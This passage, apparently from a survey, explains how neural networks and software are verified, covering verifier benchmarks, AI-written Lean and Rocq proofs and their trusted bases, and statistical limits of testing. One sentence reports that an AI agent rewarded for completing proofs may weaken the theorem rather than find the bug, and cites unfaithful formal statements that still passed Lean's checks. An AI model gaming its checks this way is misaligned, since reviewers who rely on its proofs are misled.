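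Verification is easier if engineers train the network with it in mind, although such training usually makes the network less accurate. The usual measure is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. One 2026 benchmark used networks trained in this way. If ε is the largest permitted change to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, the standard-width networks had these results:

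| Images | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Training the CIFAR-10 network to tolerate changes of 8 levels out of 255, which are barely visible, lowered its ordinary accuracy by nearly a third compared with training it for 2 levels (ε = 2). A wider version of the ε = 2 network had higher ordinary accuracy, 85.4%, but lower certified accuracy, 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images when checking the wider network, so that network may be more robust than the narrower one.

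### Networks in control loops

When a network steers a vehicle, each command changes the network's next input, so proving one command safe is not enough to prove the whole journey safe. A verifier starts with a set of possible states and bounds the network's commands over that set. It then computes every state the vehicle could reach before the next command, and repeats the process with the new set. Any overestimate in one round makes the next round's starting set larger than necessary.

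Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition on this problem, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The controllers are tiny by the standards of image classifiers, with at most a few hundred neurons in a layer. One of the tools, CORA, proved 14 of 23 instances, refuted 7 and left 2 undecided. Its results include:

| System | Hidden layers | Verdict | Time |
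|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaching a set altitude | 3 of 64 neurons | Proved | 33 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 of 64 neurons | Proved | 412 s |
| Same robot, training on sets of states | 2 of 64 neurons | Proved | 2.3 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 neurons | Undecided | 95 s |

Training the robot's controller on whole sets of states instead of single ones made the proof about 180 times faster. For the spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set grew too large to be useful. One of the 14 proofs, for a pole balanced on a cart, covers only part of the required starting conditions. CORA shrank the range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, leaving less than 3% of the original volume.

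An aircraft benchmark shows how a simplification can weaken a guarantee. A network tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. The aircraft must avoid a near-collision whatever the pilot chooses. Because some tools cannot track every choice, the benchmark's rules allow either of two assumptions: the pilot chooses the middle acceleration, or the pilot chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. CORA proved safety for two of four initial descent rates under the first assumption and for only one under the second. Even the second assumption may miss the worst case, because a choice that looks harmless now could lead to worse advice later.

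### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verification theory assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different processors add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines. Rounding can therefore undermine a proof, either by making the verifier's bound slightly too low or by making the installed network compute a slightly different function from the formula in the proof.

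This problem arose in the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the requirement on one machine but not on another, so they published two sets of scores. The first set counted only exact violations on the organisers' machine, and the second allowed an error of one in a million. The choice mattered most for SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and may declare a property proved if the range of outputs it finds is safe. On SafeNLP, SobolBox reported 795 of 1,080 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 647 of the same 1,080, so at least 362 properties received both verdicts. Across the regular track, the organisers counted 55 wrong answers from SobolBox under the exact rule and 437 with the tolerance.

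Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance relaxes the requirement, so one tool can be right that the original property holds while another has a valid counterexample to the relaxed version. In 2026, the organisers accepted a counterexample as proof that another tool was wrong only if it violated the requirement with no tolerance in a fixed software environment. A counterexample that came within 0.0001 of violating the requirement still earned points. This makes the scoring repeatable, but the reference environment also rounds, so the result does not show what the network would do on other hardware.

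Some verifiers account for rounding errors. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds remain sound in floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU, but they do not claim this for its faster GPU mode. Engineers can also leave a safety margin. For example, if the limit on an output is 1 and rounding can change the output by at most 0.01, they can prove that it stays below 0.99.

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. Two of the benchmarks test for these. One uses logic puzzles with known answers, and the other hides counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. In the 2026 regular track, eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. α,β-CROWN received one penalty, and Agate received 955, most of them because of a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples.

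A false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while the next best tool reported 123. No tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known violations, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that an independent program can check.

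### Fog, new cameras and new users

Most image benchmarks use a small "ball" around a photograph, in which every colour value may change by at most ε. Such a ball can represent an attacker's invisible changes, but seldom a change in operating conditions. One network in the traffic-sign benchmark classified 96.5% of German signs correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese signs of the same kinds. A photograph of a sign from another country differs from every German photograph by far more than the few colour levels per pixel that such a ball allows.

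Enlarging the ball doesn't help. With ε at 128 out of 255, the ball around every photograph contains the same uniform grey image. A classifier whose label didn't change within any of these balls would have to give every photograph the same label.

A *semantic perturbation set* instead contains the images that a particular real-world change could produce. A simple model of fog replaces each colour value p with

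*t·p + (1 − t)·w,*

where w is the brightness of the fog and t is the share of light that gets through. Engineers can place this formula in front of the network as an extra layer and verify all values of t between, say, 0.7 and 1. The changes to individual pixels can be large, but a single number controls them all, so the set contains no unrelated images. Real fog thickens with distance and scatters headlights, and a proof based on this formula covers neither effect.

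A second network can learn to generate input changes that nobody can write as a formula. One VNN-COMP benchmark joins a digit classifier to a network trained to slant handwritten digits. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 64 of the benchmark's 72 instances and refuted the other 8. The proofs cover the slants that the generator can produce, which may differ from those in real handwriting.

The MetaRoom benchmark covers camera movement in indoor scenes. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 instances in 2026, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree. The benchmark also converts each movement into separate lower and upper limits for every pixel. These limits ignore how pixels change together, so they allow images that no camera movement could produce.

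For text, SafeNLP starts with sentences such as questions about whether a chatbot is human. It generates variants of them by changing the spelling, changing words, and paraphrasing with a language model. Another model turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the input set is the smallest box containing these lists. The verifier then checks whether a small classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. A counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new user's phrasing may fall outside it. The proof covers only the classifier, not the model that converts sentences into numbers.

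### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a certificate without analysing the network's internal calculations, so it works for much larger networks. The system adds random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the network answers "stop sign" for 99% of the noisy copies. An attacker would benefit most if all the other answers lay together beyond a flat boundary. Since 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, that boundary would be 2.33σ away. An attacker who moves the image by less than this distance leaves more than half of the copies on the "stop sign" side, so the majority answer stays the same. In general, if the most common answer has probability p above one half, no change smaller than

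*R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)*

can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result in 2019. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

The certificate is probabilistic because the system estimates p from a sample. It uses a cautious lower limit on p, which might have a 0.1% chance of being too high. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, this limit is about 0.99993, so the certified distance cannot exceed 3.8σ. More noise extends the distance but makes the images harder to classify. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, not to the original network run without noise, and taking that vote means running the network many times for each decision.

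If its estimate of p is right, a smoothing certificate covers every point within the distance R. Some tools offer a weaker probabilistic guarantee. The verification tool NNV, for example, can use conformal prediction, a statistical method, on networks that are too large for its exact analysis. Such methods bound how often a randomly drawn input would violate the prediction, so a rare counterexample may remain inside the region.

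### The largest certified models

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGGNet-16, with 138 million parameters. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used smoothing on a larger system, which combined a noise-removing network of 552 million parameters with an image classifier of 305 million. They certified 71% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, against changes of up to 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image with 150,528 colour values, alters each value by a third of one level out of 255.

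Language models are far larger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 and over 1,000 times as many as the smoothed system. The developers of NeuralSAT have started working on verifying GPT models, but none of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe requires a guarantee about text that a language model writes.

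Language models are hard to verify partly because of their size, but also because engineers have no formula that separates dangerous text from harmless text. An image certificate guarantees that one label stays the same under small changes, whereas for a language model, engineers would want to know that no prompt leads to dangerous instructions. Smoothing can handle text by randomly deleting or replacing words, but the certificate covers only a limited number of altered words, and a user can rephrase an entire request. Some researchers hope that understanding a network's inner mechanism will allow shorter proofs. For now, the competition comes closest to a guarantee for chatbots with SafeNLP, whose 4,000-parameter classifiers could filter the input to a larger model.

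## Machine-checked proofs of software and what they assume

A neural-network verifier can contain a bug that nobody notices, because few outsiders can check its proofs. Software engineers can reduce this risk with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Lean and Rocq are the most common in recent work. Until recently, experts needed years to write such proofs for even a small program, but AI systems now write them in weeks.

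### How one proof covers every input

Suppose a program searches a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the part that remains. If that part runs from position a to position b, the program computes the middle as

*m = (a + b)/2, rounded down.*

A *specification* is a precise statement of what the code must do. Here, the specification is that m lies between a and b whenever 0 ≤ a ≤ b. The proof is that a + b is at least 2a and at most 2b, so half of it lies between a and b, and rounding down cannot take it below the whole number a. The proof assumes only that 0 ≤ a ≤ b, so it holds for every such pair.

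The program can still fail on a real computer, because the proof assumes ordinary arithmetic, in which whole numbers can be any size. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, and a total above 2,147,483,647 then typically wraps round to a negative number. If a is 1.5 billion and b is 2 billion, the program computes the middle as −397,483,648 instead of 1.75 billion.

Engineers therefore also need a *formal semantics*, a mathematical description of what each instruction does to the computer's memory. With a semantics that includes wrapping, the proof fails at its first step, because a + b may be less than 2a. The usual fix is to compute a + (b − a)/2. Nothing wraps, since b − a is never larger than b. The new proof covers all 2.3 quintillion pairs of 32-bit positions, which would take 73 years to test at a billion per second.

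Programs that read files also need an invariant, for example that the reading position never passes the end of the file. If every instruction preserves the invariant, the length of the file does not matter.

A small part of the proof assistant, called the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules of logic, no matter who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that proofs are one of the best uses of language models because if a model writes nonsense, the kernel rejects it and the model has to try again.

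Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Lean checked the proof, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library of mathematical proofs. Without that comparison, the checked proof could have been of a different theorem. Most software has no standard statement of what it should do that could be used for such a comparison.

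### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for the proof to mean what its readers think it means. It includes the kernel, the logical axioms, the semantics, the specification, and any assumptions written into the theorem. The proof is not part of the trusted base, however long it is, because the kernel checks it.

Tools that translate code into the proof assistant's language also belong to the trusted base. The Ethereum Foundation lists what readers must trust in a set of proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The list includes an official description of the RISC-V instruction set, a tool that translates this description into Lean, and another that translates SP1's rules from the programming language Rust. Readers must also trust the theorem statements and any axioms or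 hypotheses.

The size of the trusted base depends partly on which form of the program engineers verify. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the machine instructions that a processor runs, so a proof about source code applies to the running program only if that translation is correct. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues for verifying the machine instructions directly. This makes the proofs longer, but it removes the compiler from the trusted base, and the same method works for programs in any language.

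Working from source code also has advantages. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a method that translates Rust code, as programmers wrote it, into Lean, so that proofs can be kept current as the code changes. AI agents write the proofs, which adds nothing to the trusted base. The agents may also help write specifications, which are part of the trusted base, so the researchers review and test them.

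### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

A fuzz test runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used open-source libraries. In each test, a short piece of code called the entry point passes the input to the library. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented work with the company Theorem in which Claude turned such tests into proofs.

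EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. They show that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers add to stop the program if something is wrong). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The work took a few weeks.

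The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

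A proof that depended on a fix does not apply to copies of the library without that fix. Claude found no proof for some entry points, so 239 is not a success rate.

The guarantee holds within a model of the computer, and each part of the model leaves something out:

| Part of the model | What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | RISC-V instructions as modelled | x86 and ARM versions, faulty hardware |
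| Operating system | Linux as modelled | Other systems, differences between the model and real Linux |
| Threads | One | Errors that arise when several threads run at once |
| Linking | Library code built into the program | Library code loaded when the program starts |
| Memory | A fixed budget | Machines that offer more or less |
| Input | Under 64 MB, through the entry point | Larger inputs, functions that the test never calls |
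| Property | Normal exit without a crash or memory error | Wrong answers |

These gaps affect most users. Leip quotes Anthropic's observation that most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load them dynamically with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The proofs cover RISC-V programs built with musl, a simpler C library. Each library's source code may be the same, but the machine instructions and the code around them differ. A user on an ordinary laptop benefits from the bug fixes and has some reason to trust the source code more, but the proofs do not cover the machine code that runs there.

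The property is also weaker than correctness. A decompression library that turned every file into a blank page would satisfy it, as long as the library never crashed. In a separate part of the project, Claude proved a stronger property, that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method conforms to its published standard.

Leip's team at the security company Zellic, working with V12, is trying to bring such proofs to x86 and glibc, which is much harder. For example, a function that compares two strings has 14 instructions in musl's RISC-V version and 316 in the glibc version for the team's processor. The team has published a proof that covers every run of one small program, from when Linux starts it until it exits. The proof assumes that the processor matches the one in the team's test machine, that Linux doesn't refuse certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside the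 program interferes with it. The theorem doesn't rule out a crash while glibc is starting up, before the programmer's own code begins.

### Signal's encryption and its attackers

A messaging app has to do more than avoid crashes, because an attacker may read messages without disturbing the program. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption used in the Signal app. In the system, built at Google DeepMind, one AI agent writes specifications under human guidance, and other agents search for proofs. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

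The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, resting on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and processor semantics. For every trusted line there are 250 that nobody needs to read. The proofs cover the handshake, in which two phones agree on secret keys, and the "ratchet" that keeps changing the keys afterwards. Among the properties are:

- forward secrecy, which means that stealing today's keys does not reveal earlier messages;
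- post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again some time after a theft of keys;
- authentication, which means that a message comes from the person it appears to come from.

A security proof for a cryptographic protocol must cover everything an attacker may do under the conditions it admits. Cryptographers describe attackers in two ways. A *computational* proof allows the attacker to run any efficient algorithm and shows that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of the basic methods it is built from, such as an encryption scheme. A *symbolic* proof assumes those methods are perfect and allows the attacker to intercept, replay and recombine messages but not, for instance, to guess a key.

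EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes proofs against two kinds of attacker. The computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers, under stated assumptions about the basic cryptographic methods. A symbolic proof shows that the handshake stays secret against a future attacker with a quantum computer. This second guarantee is narrower because it covers only the handshake and assumes the underlying cryptography is secure.

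The verified program is a small command-line tool, linked with libsignal, that handles conversations between two people. The proofs do not cover key generation. If a phone produced predictable keys, an attacker could guess them and read the messages, even though the theorems about the later steps would still be true.

On the hardware side, the proofs rely on a description of AArch64, ARM's 64-bit instruction set, and cover only the behaviour it includes. Such a description normally specifies the result of each instruction, but not its timing or the chip's power use, and attackers have used both to recover cryptographic keys from other systems. Ruling out these attacks requires a description that includes timing or power, or separate tests on the chip.

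The researchers also checked whether their specification was strict enough to catch real mistakes by putting two historical bugs back into test versions of the program. The agents proved that each bug violated a symbolic security theorem. Two bugs are a small sample, though, and both were of a known kind.

### Bugs in verified software

Software that was proved correct has still failed in use. In a 2017 study, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs violated assumptions that the proofs relied on, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified code. For example, a proof may assume that the network routines deliver each message whole or not at all. If those routines cut long messages short,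 the verified code receives input that the proof doesn't cover.

Every proof about part of a program relies on assumptions about the code around it. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents to verify parts of a widely used decompression library. Those parts are safe if the code calling them meets stated preconditions and the functions they call behave as described. A programmer who ignores a precondition loses the guarantee, and neither the compiler nor the proof assistant will give a warning.

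An AI system can introduce new errors if it writes the model of the program as well as the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a benchmark test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep several computers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The formal models that leading AI systems wrote for this benchmark scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the real program.

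The theorem can also misstate what was meant to be proved. In one example, researchers gave a translation program the deliberately false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". (The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45.) The program translated it into a theorem about whole numbers x. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is vacuously true and a proof assistant will accept it. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an AI agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug. They cite a study in which Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

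Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different things.

### Does the difficulty move to the specification?

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the main difficulty. Their example is a queue shared by several parts of a program. Before proving anything, engineers must decide which property matters, such as never corrupting memory or releasing items in the order they arrived. They must also decide what to assume about the environment, such as whether a request for memory can fail. A proof assistant cannot make these decisions, and a valid proof based on the wrong ones is of little use.

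The problem is more serious for some properties than for others. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates universal properties, which every program should have, from those specific to one program. Memory safety is universal, so engineers can define it once and use the definition everywhere. A property such as "every voter can only vote once" needs its own specification, written by someone who knows what counts as a voter and a vote. Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided the bottleneck by proving universal properties and taking the rest from existing tests. The Signal project could not avoid it, so people guided and approved the specifications.

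Optimists reply that engineers can review, test and reuse specifications. Leip notes that the checker and the processor model require only one-time effort, and that the statements about each program are much smaller than the proofs. Reviewing 26,000 lines is a large job, but 6.5 million would be impractical. Published standards also help, as with zlib.

Testing a model against the real program can reveal where they differ. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice CPython, the program that runs most Python code, defines what Python does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agents ran each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a different agent then reviewed the result. So far 4,071 functions have passed, and the work has produced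 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

Anthropic's project took a similar approach to a new interpreter for part of the Python language. OpenNET reports that Claude proved the interpreter correct against a formal description of Python, and that the researchers then compared it with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, but the proved interpreter still behaved differently from CPython on several hundred programs, which were known edge cases.

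The reply is convincing for processors and programming languages. Thousands of projects can share one processor model, so it is worth testing heavily, although an undetected error in it would weaken every proof that uses it. The reply is less convincing for the conditions in which a particular copy of the software runs. Engineers can test a processor model against a real chip, but the assumption that nothing outside the program interferes with it is a claim about each machine where the program is installed. The same program may run alone on one server and beside a faulty driver on the next, and reviewers cannot tell which from the specification.

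## What passing random tests can establish

A test runs the actual system, along with any faulty driver installed with it, whereas a proof covers only a model of the machine. If engineers draw the test conditions at random from those the system will meet in use, they can calculate how often it might still fail.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p and all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record, engineers can ask how large p could be before such a record became surprising. If they count anything less likely than 5% as surprising, the limit is the value of p for which

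*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.*

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

After 10,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.0003. A system used a million times a day may still fail about 300 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 million clean trials.

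A system that passes random tests may still violate the safety property under some conditions. For example, a system that fails in one condition out of 10,000 has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 random tests.

### Very low failure rates

Random testing would take far too long to be a practical way to show that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

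One possible shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In data that Butler and Finelli took from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

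Redundancy could make failures much rarer, but testing cannot rule out that redundant versions of a program fail together. Suppose three teams write separate versions and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers may all make mistakes on the same hard case. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and pairs that fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, even though joint failures would be hundreds of times as common as they would be if the versions failed independently. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than expected for independent failures.

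Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected test time of 16 days. Engineers would still need a way to check millions of answers.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is

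*t₀ / (t₀ + t).*

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of running for a million more. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of testing. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as the record of the development method, and that evidence is usually limited. If a method has succeeded in all ten projects that used it, a similar calculation gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next will succeed.

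Littlewood and Strigini also considered proofs, but in 1993 they knew of no real application simple enough for a proof to give nearly complete assurance. The AI-written proofs of compiled libraries have weakened that objection, but not their other objection that the formal description may not match the product.

### How many miles a driverless car must drive

Human drivers set an easier target than aviation. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), start from the US rates for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. They calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three claims with 95% confidence:

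| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no failures observed) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The first row uses the rule of three. The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release.

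Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now covered nearly the shortest of the distances given for deaths. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar roads, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, which works out at about 3 instead of 58.

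The evidence on injuries is therefore strong, but the evidence on deaths is inconclusive. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, and the 275 million miles would be enough to draw a conclusion about deaths only if nobody had died. Results for single cities can also rest on very little data. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over that distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have no such crashes there about 15% of the time.

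An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, also found fewer crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles, the rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Most of this evidence came from trips carrying the public, so other road users bore the risk while it accumulated. It is also weak evidence of safety elsewhere, because the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Miles driven with older software are evidence of the current version's safety only if no update has introduced a serious fault.

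### Choosing a design from samples

Engineers can also use random samples to choose a design. Suppose they record the friction and reaction delay in 1,000 randomly chosen stops, then pick the highest speed at which the vehicle would have stopped within 30 m every time. That speed will usually be slightly above the worst-case limit of 11.9 m/s, because the sample is unlikely to contain the slipperiest road and the slowest reaction together.

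A clean record means less here, because the engineers fitted the speed to the same stops that they use to judge it. The *scenario approach* of Marco Campi and Simone Garatti corrects for this. Let d be the number of quantities the engineers can adjust, N the number of sampled conditions and ε (epsilon) the share of new conditions in which they will tolerate failure. Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 that the probability of choosing a design that fails more often than ε is at most

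*Σ C(N,i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1,*

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to pick i conditions out of N. With only the speed to adjust, d is 1 and the sum reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, the expression behind the rule of three. The 1,000 stops therefore give 95% confidence that the chosen speed fails in less than 0.3% of new stops.

For larger designs, a simpler formula gives a sufficient number of samples. If β (beta) is the acceptable chance of being misled by the sample, then

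*N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d)*

is enough. For a controller with ten adjustable numbers, a failure rate of 1% and a one-in-a-million chance of being misled, this gives 4,764 samples. A design fixed before the test would need only 1,375 clean trials for the same guarantee.

Neither formula depends on the number of unknowns in the environment, so each sample could be an hour-long history of gusts, which has too many unknowns for a grid-based calculation. But the theorem assumes a convex problem, in which any blend of two designs that work in a condition also works in that condition. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. Later versions of the theory drop this assumption, but their bound depends on how many of the sampled conditions turn out to determine the design.

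### Conformal prediction

Some neural-network verifiers use conformal prediction when exact analysis is too slow. This method uses past errors to set a margin for the next one. Suppose a network estimates the distance to obstacles, and engineers measure its error on 99 randomly chosen images that were not used in training. They sort the errors from smallest to largest. The error on a new image is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th error. If that error is 1.8 m, a car that subtracts 1.8 m from every estimate will overestimate the distance at most 5% of the time.

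The argument works for any network, however large, but it guarantees only an average. Suppose 10% of images show fog, and the margin is sufficient for 99% of clear images but only 60% of foggy ones. The overall rate is 95.1%, so the guarantee holds even though the margin is insufficient for 40% of foggy images.

### When use differs from testing

The rule of three, the scenario approach and conformal prediction all assume that test and deployment conditions come from the same distribution, meaning that each condition is as likely in testing as in deployment. A car that passes 10,000 tests on dry roads could still fail on every icy road. If 5% of real roads are icy, its failure rate would be 5%, far above the 0.03% bound from the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody could use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another, because nobody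 knew how to measure the difference.

A less obvious error is to count near-identical tests as independent. If the 10,000 tests are 100 near-identical images from each of 100 drives, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, for which the bound is 3%.

*Distributionally robust* methods relax the assumption. Engineers state how far the deployment distribution may lie from the test distribution, and the method bounds the failure rate for every distribution within that distance. One common measure, total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of conditions. If it is at most δ (delta), the failure rate can rise by at most δ. Another approach limits how much more common any condition can become. After 10,000 clean trials, the results are:

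| Assumption about deployment | Bound on failure rate | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as in testing | 0.03% | 300 |
| No condition more than ten times as common as in testing | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| Total variation distance at most 0.05 | 5.03% | 50,300 |

The assumption in the middle row gives a much lower bound than the one below it, but it excludes every condition that could not have occurred in testing, such as ice when all the tests were run in summer.

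A third measure, Wasserstein distance, depends on how far conditions have to move, so it suits small, gradual changes. Suppose all 10,000 tested roads had a friction coefficient at least 0.05 above the value at which the car fails, and that friction in use is 0.001 lower on average. Friction can have dropped by 0.05 or more on at most 2% of roads, so the failure rate is at most 2.03%.

Engineers cannot estimate the distance from the test data, which come from only one of the two distributions, so they or a regulator have to choose it. They can look at how much conditions differed between two past winters or two cities, but the next change may be larger. At a total variation distance of 1, the largest possible, every distribution is allowed, including one that puts all its weight on the worst condition. The failure bound can then be below 100% only if the system is safe in every condition,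 which is what worst-case verification checks.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers may test a language model on a few thousand requests before millions of people use it. A model's answers vary at random, so a request that produced a harmless answer in testing may produce a harmful one later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation to forecast failures that have not yet occurred.

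A request's *elicitation probability* is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For a particular harmful sentence, testers can calculate this directly from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. Even if a thousand attempts all fail to produce the sentence, testers still learn the small probability that each would have produced it.

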